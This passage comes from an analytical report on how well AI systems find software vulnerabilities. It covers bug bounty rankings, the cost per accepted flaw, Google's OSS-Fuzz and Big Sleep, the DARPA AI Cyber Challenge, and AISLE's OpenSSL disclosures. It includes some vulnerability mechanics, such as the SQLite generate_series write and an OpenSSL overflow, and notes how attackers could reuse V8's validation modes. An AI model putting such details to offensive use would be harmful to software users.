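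Later rankings from other platforms support the observation about who was on top. YesWeHack (2026) noted that a hunter called rabhi briefly trailed a newcomer by five points on the European platform early in the year. By late spring, YesWeHack ranked him first for both the year and the second quarter. Microsoft's *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2026 Q1 security researchers!* (2026) lists Brad Schlintz, wtm and Suresh Chelladurai as the overall leaders for the first quarter. But names reveal little about how people work, and Microsoft listed "Anonymous" in two of the top three places for Windows flaws in both that quarter and the previous one.

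The essay's conclusion is weaker than its observation. HackerOne had put companies and individuals on separate lists, so no company could push a freelancer off the individual list, however good its AI was. Freelancers were also handing more of their work to AI. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) describe how two hunters, one of them a full-time cardiologist, built a system that found 126 flaws in the first half of 2026. They write that AI agents had only sped up their work until Claude 4.6, when the agents began finding bugs independently. If the two hunters had topped a leaderboard, a reader could easily have counted that as a win for freelancers over AI.

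Zorz (2026) interviewed Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, that November for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. She said AI was good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but still less reliable with business logic, and that people were better at judging how much a flaw mattered to the organisation. She declined to predict how long this would last. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of hunters said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties.

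Shinobi says its experience with business logic was the opposite. It lists 161 flaws, including 17 in business logic and 113 in permissions or logins. Only six were cross-site scripting (XSS), the flaw that made up 78% of hackbots' valid reports in the year to June 2025. Permission and login flaws also made up nearly half of those FireCompass listed by type, and Thacker and JD found many too. XBOW's validators could rarely confirm such flaws from outside, so the shift toward them from XSS is better evidence of progress than any of the first-place rankings. The shift probably overstates progress somewhat, because Shinobi chose to report mainly high- and critical-severity flaws, which would exclude a lot of XSS.

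Both sides have a commercial interest, since Sprague's company sells access to human hunters and Shinobi sells an alternative to them. Evidence from outside bug bounties is mixed but changing quickly. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that AI-assisted teams were faster in contests on the training platform Hack The Box, while the top human team solved more challenges. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The individual rankings gave little indication of this result.

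### Thacker's break-even point

Joseph Thacker, one of the hackbot's two builders, had earlier argued in *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends* that the economics change once a hackbot earns more in bounties than it costs to run. This threshold does not depend on rank. Until a hackbot reaches it, somebody has to subsidise the system, as XBOW's investors did. Hunters with a profitable bot can use its earnings to pay for a second, and Thacker expected them to run as many as they could.

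A hackbot breaks even when the average payment for an accepted report equals the average cost of getting one accepted. FireCompass did not publish its bounties, but its budget of $5,000 a month for three months works out to roughly $790 for each of its 19 accepted reports. If all 19 had earned HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, the company would have made $20,710, for a profit of about $5,700 on its $15,000 budget. At that average, it would have needed payment for at least 14 reports to break even.

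That profit depends on what the $5,000 covered. FireCompass's blog describes it as cloud and AI computing, while its press release says it also included human oversight. The company had one shift of reviewers a day. If that meant eight hours every weekday, it adds up to about 520 hours over the quarter, and the entire $15,000 would have paid the reviewers only $29 an hour, with nothing left for computing. If the $15,000 covered only computing and reviewers cost a hypothetical $50 an hour, the result changes completely:

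| | Computing and review both within $15,000 | Review costs extra |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $15,000 | $41,000 |
| Cost per accepted report | $790 | $2,160 |
| Result at the average bounty | $5,700 profit | $20,300 loss |

Thacker and JD believe that in December 2025 skilled hunters became able to find thousands of dollars in bounties by spending hundreds on tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). They itemise about $38,000 in payments and mention another of $15,000, but they did not publish their total costs. Luke Stephens, another hunter, says top hunters spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on AI, according to tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?* If Thacker and JD together spent $3,000 a month for five months, they would have kept about $38,000 of the $53,000. If each also worked ten hours a week, they would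 have earned around $87 an hour, which makes their claim quite believable.

But this is two experts breaking even with a hackbot, which is some way from autonomous hacking. About 80% of the system's raw findings were false alarms. A second AI agent that tried to disprove them only cut this to about 60%, so somebody still had to discard about three false alarms for every two real flaws.

The threshold also depends on prices. HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions had grown 76% in a year, while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, wrote that researchers earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, up more than 25%. If valid reports grew by 76% and payments by 26%, the average payment per valid report fell by about 28%. This estimate is rough because the periods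 do not match exactly and some reports went to unpaid programmes, but it fits Stephens's view that AI has increased the supply of bugs and pushed payouts down.

Better AI could therefore push hackbots back below break-even. Thacker, in *The Future of Bug Bounty*, imagines a company that runs its own agent for $50 a day, catches 80% of what people find, and so has little reason to pay outsiders for the same flaws. Attackers' income would not fall along with bounties, because it comes from victims.

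### Is cost per accepted flaw a better signal?

Cost per accepted flaw avoids many of the problems with rank, since it does not improve when a rival stops competing or a company picks a narrower filter. It is also closer to what an attacker would want to know.

Bug bounty rankings can even reflect changes that have little to do with how capable the models are. PentesterLab (2026) describes how the researcher Eddie Zhang tested AI tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent missed it after nearly 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model on a local machine found it every time by reading the code file by file, using 120 million tokens. The local model was not necessarily smarter, but each extra token cost little more than electricity, so Zhang could afford to have it read every file, and attackers can do the same.

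The main difficulty is deciding which flaws to count. Other hunters had already reported 58 of the flaws that FireCompass found. Including those duplicates cuts the cost per flaw from $790 to about $195 and raises the company's success rate from 13% to 51% of reports. HackerOne's average is 25%, so FireCompass's rate is either about half the average or about twice it. The company blames the duplicates on having only one review shift, which left real findings in a queue while others reported the same bugs. Another possible cause is that hunters rely on the same few models. Sprague has warned that people who do so will share blind spots, and they may well find the same bugs too.

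It makes sense to include duplicates when forecasting attacks, because a criminal can exploit a flaw that someone else found first if the owner hasn't fixed it yet. However, a company can make the number look better by choosing easy targets, leaving out staff time or counting a minor flaw the same as a critical one. Thacker and JD describe 89% of their findings as confirmed real, but that figure includes reports that programmes were still reviewing.

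Senders' costs also leave out what recipients spend on reviewing the reports. In *Agents vs. agents*, Kakavas puts the cost of AI triage at $2 a report for the software company Elastic, with decisions that match a person's 85% of the time. FireCompass filed about eight reports for each one accepted, so even at that price, triage would add about $16 per accepted flaw.

Cost per real flaw is more informative than rank if the vendor also publishes the hours of human work, the severity of the flaws and how it chose its targets. None of these vendors has published all of that.

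### Ranking by money

Another option is to rank hunters by their total bounty earnings, as Google's *0x0A Leaderboard* already does. Microsoft was still using points for the first quarter of 2026, and told researchers that it might adjust their scores if its assessment criteria changed. Switching to bounty amounts would base each hunter's rank on what Microsoft was willing to pay.

Ranking hunters by money would stop a system from rising on hundreds of unpaid reports, as XBOW probably did, but it gives too much weight to a few large payouts. Immunefi's *Whitehat Leaderboard* (2026) scores hunters by their earnings and by the number and severity of their paid reports. In July 2026, its leader had earned $14.4 million from seven reports and the runner-up $10 million from two, while the hunter in fifth place had earned $3.6 million from 60 paid reports. An AI system could therefore become very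 good at finding ordinary flaws without ever ranking near the top, and a mediocre system could rank there after a single lucky find.

### When everyone uses AI

Changing the scoring does not solve another problem, which is that few human competitors now work without AI. Prins reported that 20% of the hunters HackerOne surveyed in 2024 called AI an essential part of their work. By 2026, nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers used frontier models, according to Sprague in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. Using a model is a much weaker criterion than finding it essential, so the two figures do not measure the growth exactly.

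The AI entrants also rely on people. Shinobi's staff set up the targets, created some of the accounts, checked every flaw by hand and adapted the reports before sending them. Thacker and JD have much the same arrangement, although Shinobi competes as a business.

According to Sprague, HackerOne also now gives triage priority to researchers with a record of valid, non-duplicate findings, so others wait longer. A capable new AI system could therefore rank below an established hunter while its reports are still in the queue.

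Even a perfectly fair ranking would not show an improvement that every hunter shared. Suppose three hunters earn 1,000, 800 and 600 points a quarter, and a new model doubles what each of them finds. They would then earn 2,000, 1,600 and 1,200 points, and the ranking would stay the same, even though attackers with the same model might also find twice as many flaws. The platform's totals would rise, but they would also rise if more people joined or more companies opened their systems to testing.

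## AI in Google's open-source bug finding, from OSS-Fuzz to Big Sleep

Bug bounty rankings compare hunters with each other, but Google's projects for finding flaws in open-source software have no such ranking. Readers have to judge them by what they found and how they found it. Google began using language models for this work in August 2023, about a year before XBOW started its campaign on HackerOne.

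At first the models helped only with fuzzing, an older automatic technique. In 2024 Google added Big Sleep, the agent that later found the cookie flaw in curl. Big Sleep reads source code looking for mistakes, much as a person would.

### Fuzzing and fuzz targets

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. To test an image library, for example, a fuzzer starts with a few valid pictures, changes or deletes some bytes, and runs the library on the result. It also records which code each input reaches. When an altered picture reaches code that no earlier one did, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Over millions of runs, the fuzzer can reach code deep in a program without understanding what the program is for.

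A library doesn't run by itself, so somebody has to write a fuzz target (also called a harness), a short program that takes the fuzzer's raw bytes and passes them to a particular function. The choice of targets limits what fuzzing can find. If no target calls the function that reads colour profiles, the fuzzer could run for years without testing it.

In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. Only 264 of the bugs were potential security vulnerabilities. The others were still worth fixing, but many crashes are no use to an attacker.

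### Language models as target writers

Writing a good fuzz target takes time and some knowledge of the library. Google (2024) divides the job into five steps:

1. Draft the target.
2. Fix any errors that stop it compiling.
3. Run it briefly and correct obvious mistakes.
4. Run it for longer and work out what caused each crash.
5. Fix the flaws.

In August 2023 a language model could handle the first two steps, drafting a fuzz target and revising it in response to compiler errors. By November 2024 it could handle the first four. Part of the improvement came from giving the model more of the project's own code, such as function definitions and existing tests, so it had to guess less.

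The AI-written targets reached new code in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January 2024, and added more than 370,000 lines of code to OSS-Fuzz's coverage. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The new targets found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades. It lets the program write outside the memory set aside for it, which can crash an application or possibly let an attacker run code. The Hacker News (2024) lists the flaw as medium severity, with a CVSS score of 4.3.

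The 26 vulnerabilities found with AI-written targets are a small number for OSS-Fuzz, which had found over 11,000 in eight years. At that average rate, it would have found about 2,000 in the year and a half that Google spent on the AI work, so the AI-written targets added a little over 1%.

The OpenSSL flaw lasted so long partly because nobody had looked there. According to Google, no existing human-written target could have found it. A flaw in cJSON, a small data-format library, is better evidence that the AI-written targets added something, because an AI-written target found it in a function that a human-written one already tested. Coverage only counts the lines that ran, and the same lines can behave differently under different settings, so a tested function can still contain undiscovered flaws.

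It is hard to say how much AI has contributed since. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* summarises the latest itemised totals from the project's code repository: over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. About a quarter of the bugs are vulnerabilities, as in 2017. In July 2026, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) mentioned only "tens of thousands of bugs". Neither source separates flaws found by AI-written targets from the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI share is still around 1% or is now most of the total.

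### How Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite

Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws. Its agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, writes an input that should trigger the suspected mistake, runs the program in a debugger and revises the hypothesis. A fuzzer instead generates inputs without a hypothesis and monitors the program for failures.

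Google Project Zero (2024) describes the first real vulnerability Big Sleep found, in the database engine SQLite. The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the change hadn't fixed. This is easier than an open-ended search, because one mistake often has a similar one nearby.

The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified a possible flaw in how SQLite handled certain search conditions. It adapted a test from the code change, but the test failed because it needed an extension that was not installed. The agent then searched the source code for a built-in substitute and chose generate_series, a feature that produces a table of numbers. Its next attempts crashed the program, though in a slightly different place from the one it had been investigating.

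The bug arose because one function in generate_series did not handle a special column number. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero but uses −1 for the built-in row identifier. The function subtracted one and used the result, −2, as a position in a list, so it wrote to memory before the start of the list. In the test build, a check detected the invalid position and stopped the program. A release build would have lacked that check, and the stray write would have corrupted a pointer (a stored memory address) that the program was about to use. Project Zero judged this likely to be exploitable. The developers fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

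A one-line query could trigger the flaw, so the team wondered why years of fuzzing had missed it. One of the existing fuzzing targets left out generate_series, and another contained an older version of the function. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right program for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. This is fairly good evidence that Big Sleep could find flaws that fuzzing tends to miss, although the team acknowledged that the fuzzer it used, AFL, is poorly suited to text formats such as database queries. The team concluded that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

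### The human role from 2024 to 2026

People did a good deal of the work in 2024. They chose SQLite because a team in a DARPA contest had recently found a bug there. They also removed trivial code changes by hand and adjusted the prompt. Since then their part has shrunk, at least for some targets:

| Date | What Big Sleep found | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | SQLite flaw, before release | Chose the target, filtered the code changes, adjusted the prompt |
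| July 2025 | CVE-2025-6965 in SQLite | Supplied a lead from threat intelligence |
| August 2025 | First batch of 20 flaws, in FFmpeg, ImageMagick and other projects | Checked each finding before reporting it |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine; no total published | Built test modes that let agents confirm findings automatically |

The July 2025 find bears most directly on real attacks. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that only attackers had known about the flaw and that they might exploit it. Information from Google's threat analysts led Big Sleep to the flaw, and Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit one. The Record reported this as Google's claim. If the claim is right, Big Sleep was able to find a flaw that attackers considered worth using. But the attackers found it first, and Google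 did not publish the information its analysts provided, so it is unclear how much searching Big Sleep had to do.

Google told reporters that the agent had found and reproduced all 20 flaws in the batch without human help, according to a statement that Slashdot reprinted. A human expert then reviewed the findings, a step that TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* describes as a guard against false positives. XBOW worked under much the same arrangement that summer. *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Big Sleep also found CVE-2025-9132, a high-severity flaw in V8 that Google fixed in August.

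By mid-2026, Big Sleep was running on V8 as a "fully automated pipeline", according to The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026). V8's developers had added test modes that show whether a crash affects the version people use or only an experimental feature. Google's agents could then validate every finding themselves and report only real bugs. The update attributes the change to these test modes rather than to a better model. Whether an agent can work without a human reviewer therefore depends partly on the program it is testing.

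Google has not published a running total for Big Sleep, and Chrome's much larger numbers are not a substitute. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) announced that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. By the end of July, Google had patched over 1,800 that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*, and Google confirmed that AI was behind the surge. But the Chrome team had built a separate Gemini-based system in early 2026 to search the whole browser, and outside researchers had sent more reports by March than in all of 2025. Google did not say how many of the 1,072 bugs each source had found.

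Some of Big Sleep's work now leaves no public record. Every 24 hours, Google runs it on all new Chrome code, along with CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs flaws. In May 2026 this kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. Google publishes every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version, but it need not publish flaws it catches earlier. If developers catch more flaws this way, the public count could fall even as the AI improves.

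Google also decides what to announce. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, pointed out that Google is not a neutral party, since it benefits when its findings reduce confidence in competitors' products. Its AI business also benefits from impressive finds. This conflict of interest matters more for Chrome, where Google finds, rates, fixes and publishes most of the flaws itself, than for SQLite and curl, where outside maintainers confirmed the flaws.

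### The AI Cyber Challenge and its known denominator

The DARPA contest that led Google to look for bugs in SQLite, the AI Cyber Challenge, used planted flaws, and its results show how many of them the AI missed. Google's counts do not include missed flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for about 143 hours without human intervention.

The seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first miscounted the planted flaws as 70, so it announced 77% and 61%, which CyberScoop and others reported. Each system's own share was probably lower than these combined figures.

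| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Code repositories searched | 5 | 28 |

The jump from 37% to 86% probably exaggerates a year's technical progress, because the organisers also loosened the rules, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). In the semifinal, systems had to run in a tightly restricted environment. In the final, which followed three practice rounds, each team ran its own system on cloud servers, with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

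The 86% is also a rate for planted flaws, not an estimate of the share AI can find in ordinary software. The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones, supplied ready-made fuzz targets to start from, and did not score the five challenges that lacked them. The 18 real finds, like Big Sleep's, can't be converted into a success rate because there is no known total to divide them by.

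Even in a controlled contest, the ranking was a poor guide to skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running. Several systems appear to have broken down, possibly because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space.

The points for proving flaws are more informative. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most, 70.1 to Team Atlanta's 79.6. It relied on conventional fuzzing and used language models mainly for supporting jobs such as generating starting inputs. So even in August 2025, a system could come close to the best at finding flaws with little help from AI. This fits Project Zero's view ten months earlier that a well-aimed fuzzer was still as good as Big Sleep.

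The contest also published its costs, which the bug bounty vendors mostly did not. DARPA's announcement gives an average of $152 per task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on another's bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, planted and real. A single team would have needed less, since that figure covers seven teams searching the same code and writing patches for it.

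### Why memory-safety flaws dominate

Most of the named flaws so far have been memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. They are common in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves, and they are unusually easy to confirm. A developer can compile the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that puts off-limits zones around blocks of memory and stops the program when it touches one. The check doesn't require knowing what the program is meant to do, adds only some computing time, and works equally well on inputs from a fuzzer or an AI agent. It does not detect access-control or business-logic flaws, which cause no memory error.

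The effect is visible in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a set of 77 confirmed flaws from 43 open-source projects for testing how well language models find bugs. AddressSanitizer is used to determine whether a model has found the flaw in 53 cases (69%), and 68 of the 77 flaws are in C or C++ code. The selection partly reflects the benchmark's reliance on fuzz targets, but the AI systems that search such code also rely on them. Repairs follow the same pattern, as the automatic patches that OSS-Fuzz introduced in July 2026 are only for memory-safety flaws in C and C++.

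XBOW's validators favoured cross-site scripting for much the same reason. But memory-safety flaws are often more dangerous, because a stray memory write can sometimes give an attacker control of the whole machine. A count of AI-found memory flaws therefore better reflects what serious attackers want than XBOW's score did.

Automatic checks can cover other types of flaw. The planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge belonged to 34 categories, including path traversal (tricking a program into opening files it should not) and command injection. The final also included 23 planted flaws in Java, which prevents most memory errors. Success rates on planted flaws were similar in C and Java, but the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C.

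Chrome's Gemini-based system may depend less on crashes, because it analyses source code without running it. A second "critic" agent checks the findings against developers' notes about which parts of the browser should trust each other. The system's best-known find is a flaw, more than 13 years old, that an attacker could use to make the browser read a user's local files. A memory checker might not detect such a flaw. Google has published few such examples, so it's unclear how much the mix of flaws found has changed.

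### From a crash to a usable flaw

The 370,000 newly covered lines that Google reports are lines that a fuzzer ran for the first time, and they may contain no flaws. A crash is stronger evidence of a flaw, but the flaw could be in the fuzz target instead of the library.

New AI-written targets often crash because the target itself is faulty. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes a system that wrote targets for 23 open-source projects and produced 81 crashes, 37 from real bugs in the libraries and 44 from faulty targets. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports a worse ratio on 11 projects, with 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes happened because the target called an internal function before setting up the library, or gave the function the wrong buffer size.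 A real program would not do that, so an attacker could not exploit the crash.

Kilian and Ingram nevertheless put the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz at close to zero. Both figures can be right if OSS-Fuzz counts only what it reports to maintainers, after removing faulty targets, while the two experiments counted every crash. Anyone comparing totals needs to know whether they include every crash or only reported bugs.

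The first experiment cost about $800 in language-model fees, or $22 for each of the 37 real bugs. That figure excludes computing and staff time, and not every bug is a vulnerability, so it isn't comparable with the contest's $5,000. Still, it suggests that model fees are no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of search, for defenders or attackers.

An attacker still needs a way to deliver the harmful input to a real program, and enough control over the result to do something useful. Exploiting the 2024 SQLite flaw would have required running a chosen query on a copy of SQLite that included generate_series. The old Chrome flaw was useful only to an attacker who had already taken over the part of the browser that displays web pages, which normally requires a second flaw. Attackers also have to get past defences that make memory errors harder to exploit.

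Fuzzing and code-reading results are a poor guide to how many attacks will follow. For example, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws that large firms disclosed after getting early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether Google's projects gave earlier warning

Google's Big Sleep found the SQLite flaw about eight months before XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard, and the AI-written fuzz targets exposed other flaws around the time of that discovery. These early results came from some of the most heavily tested software in the world, where a new flaw is stronger evidence of the finder's ability than one on a rarely examined website.

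But few readers would have taken them as a warning, because there were only 27 flaws, most of them obscure, and Big Sleep's own developers thought a fuzzer would do as well. Chrome's surge in fixes didn't begin until April 2026, according to SecurityWeek. That was ten months after XBOW's success, and by then several companies were competing on HackerOne's business leaderboard. Anyone waiting for Google's totals to rise would have been warned later than someone watching the rankings.

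The best early evidence came from descriptions of what the AI did. Project Zero's account of the SQLite search describes an agent that recovered from a failed test and found a flaw that 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing had missed. Later updates showed people doing fewer and fewer of the steps, a change that no leaderboard records and that is close to the definition of autonomy.

The progress on V8 is especially relevant to attackers because they can copy much of it. V8 is open source, and its developers have published instructions for the test modes that allowed Big Sleep to run without human reviewers. An attacker with a capable model could use the same modes to check the model's findings, and would not have to report them.

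## OpenSSL and Firefox as tests of AI's share of discoveries

A total like Google's can rise simply because the company searches more software. One way to avoid this problem is to measure what share of a single project's newly disclosed flaws AI found. Every searcher then examines the same code, and the same maintainers judge every report.

If the maintainers accept everyone's findings at the same rate and no two searchers find the same flaw, most of the terms in the earlier decomposition cancel out:

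AI's share = AI's detection rate ÷ (AI's detection rate + everyone else's detection rate)

Suppose AI finds ten flaws in a project and everyone else combined finds ten, so AI's share is 50%. If the others lose interest the next year and find only one flaw while AI finds ten again, AI's share rises to 91% even though the AI has not improved. The measure therefore works best on software that many capable people are always searching for flaws. OpenSSL, the encryption library in which Google's AI-written fuzz target found a flaw in 2024, fits that description about as well as any open-source software.

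### Twelve flaws in one release

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities*, the project's own list, credits staff of the security company AISLE with finding all of them:

| CVE | What goes wrong | Severity | Who wrote the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-15467 | An oversized value in an encrypted message overwrites memory | High | Others |
| 2025-11187 | Unchecked settings in a key file (PKCS#12) overwrite memory | Moderate | Others |
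| 2025-15468 | An unknown cipher crashes some programs that use the QUIC protocol | Low | AISLE |
| 2025-15469 | A command-line tool signs only the first 16 MB of a file | Low | Others |
| 2025-66199 | A compressed certificate uses up memory | Low | AISLE |
| 2025-68160 | Long output without line breaks overwrites memory | Low | AISLE and others |
| 2025-69418 | Up to 15 bytes of a message stay unencrypted | Low | AISLE |
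| 2025-69419 | A name in a key file causes a one-byte stray write | Low | Others |
| 2025-69420 | A malformed timestamp response causes a crash | Low | Others |
| 2025-69421 | A malformed key file causes a crash during decryption | Low | AISLE |
| 2026-22795 | A malformed key file causes a crash during parsing | Low | Others |
| 2026-22796 | Malformed signed data causes a crash | Low | Others |

The flaw rated High would be the most useful to an attacker. OpenSSL copied a value from the incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) explains that this happened before OpenSSL checked whether the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key. The flaw could cause a crash or, depending on the platform's defences, let the attacker run code on the machine. *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (Fort,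 2026) adds that NIST scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and that people quickly developed exploits for it.

The Moderate flaw also overwrites memory, but Mraz points out that applications rarely accept such key files from strangers. Six of the ten Low flaws can at worst crash a program or use up its memory. So the release contained one flaw of obvious value to attackers and many minor ones. The minor ones were still hard to find. Three of the twelve flaws had been in the code since 1998–2000, through two decades of audits and fuzzing.

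### What the system did and what people did

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, writes in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* (2026) that people chose the targets, supervised the system and improved it. The system scanned the code, sorted the suspected flaws, built exploits where needed, and wrote and tested patches. On prominent projects such as OpenSSL, staff also reviewed the reports and fixes before sending them, though Fort says this review rarely changed anything.

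That would be a high degree of autonomy in discovery, but it is the company's own description. Neither of Fort's accounts gives the staff hours, the computing cost or the number of findings that AISLE discarded.

The credits for the twelve flaws list Fort and his colleagues but no AI system, so they don't settle the matter. A search of OpenSSL's credits for the names of AI tools would have missed all twelve. The credit for the 2024 flaw, by contrast, reads "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen".

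OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed the flaws. In a statement that AISLE published, Tomas Mraz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, said the twelve issues were "all disclosed to us by AISLE" and that the reports were of high quality. Matt Caswell, the foundation's executive director, thanked the company for disclosing the flaws responsibly. Neither said how AISLE had found them.

The maintainers began using the system themselves, which is better evidence of their opinion. Fort writes that Mraz asked AISLE's analyser to review a proposed addition to OpenSSL, and that it found six possible problems, including an out-of-bounds write. AISLE had already caught six issues in 2025 before the faulty code reached a release. These earlier issues received no CVEs, so they don't count towards anyone's share of discoveries.

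### Thirteen of fourteen, or three of six

The best-known figure from this work is that AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE identifiers. The figure is correct, but the year in an identifier can differ from the year of publication, and ten of the 13 became public in January 2026. OpenSSL disclosed six flaws during 2025. AISLE found three of them, and Apple reported another, a high-severity flaw. AISLE's share for 2025 is therefore 93% by identifier year and 50% by publication date.

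AISLE's 93% share is also partly due to others finding fewer flaws than the year before. OpenSSL's list has nine flaws with 2024 identifiers, none of them from AISLE, while everyone other than AISLE found just one with a 2025 identifier. If the others had found nine again, AISLE's share would have been 13 of 22, or 59%. AISLE may have caused some of the drop by reporting flaws that others were about to find. This happened at least once, when an outside researcher called Hamza reported the Moderate flaw 33 days after AISLE did.

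Even so, thirteen accepted flaws is more than everyone together had found under the previous year's identifiers. Unlike the percentage, that count doesn't rise when others find fewer flaws.

The share changed quickly once other AI users arrived. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began to appear in the credits in April:

| Published | Flaws | Credits that include AISLE | Credits that include Anthropic or Claude |
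|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 13 March 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 and 13 August 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

AISLE's share fell from 100% in January to 11% in June. The June release was larger and had many more contributors, so the drop doesn't show that AISLE's system got worse. AISLE's five credits in April also overstate its contribution, because it shared three of them with outsiders, and one of those three flaws had eight named finders.

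By mid-2026, readers could no longer estimate AI's overall share of OpenSSL discoveries from the credits, even roughly. Ten of the 18 June flaws are credited to AISLE or Anthropic, which would put AI's share at 56% if both relied on AI for all of them. But only one June credit mentions Claude. The other finders included university researchers and staff of Tencent and Nvidia, who may have used AI. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* said only that AI had "potentially" discovered many of the flaws.

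### What the twelve left behind

*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) endorsed Fort's account, but one reader objected that the remaining flaws matter more than the ones found. Fort acknowledges that nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL contains. "Twelve out of twelve" means that AISLE found every flaw announced in that release, not every flaw in OpenSSL.

Later disclosures put an upper limit on the share of OpenSSL's flaws that AISLE had found. OpenSSL lists the versions each flaw affects. All twelve January flaws were in version 3.6.0, as were 27 of the 28 flaws it published from March to August. Version 3.6.0 therefore contained at least 39 flaws, and the January twelve were at most 31% of them. Adding the seven later flaws credited to AISLE brings its share to 19 of 39, or 49%.

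The true figures are lower, because people have kept finding flaws. stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, a third-party tracker, lists 13 more in the first 18 days of November. The June release also included another High flaw, which AISLE missed and a researcher at the security firm Calif found with Claude. It affected versions as far back as 1.0.2, so it was already in the code for AISLE to find.

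A detection rate below half is still remarkable for code this heavily tested. It also means an attacker with a similar tool could have expected to find a vulnerability that AISLE had not.

OpenSSL has had far more published flaws in 2026 than in other recent years. Its own list has nine for 2024, six for 2025 and 40 for 2026 up to 13 August. The totals on stack.watch are higher because it counts more broadly, but they follow the same pattern, with between 3 and 23 flaws for each year from 2018 to 2025 and 76 for 2026 up to 18 November. The increase could reflect better AI or more people searching, although cheap and capable AI is a plausible reason for more people to search.

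A commenter on Fort's post suggested that the AI succeeded because OpenSSL's code is in poor shape. He repeated a claim that none of the twelve flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL. If so, OpenSSL may be an easier target than its reputation suggests, and success there is weaker evidence of how AI would do elsewhere.

### How late the credits arrive

Fort called the route from discovery to published CVE "a very lagging indicator". He said the January results reflected his system as of about mid-autumn 2025. The High-severity flaw became public 44 days after AISLE reported it, and the Moderate-severity one after 138 days.

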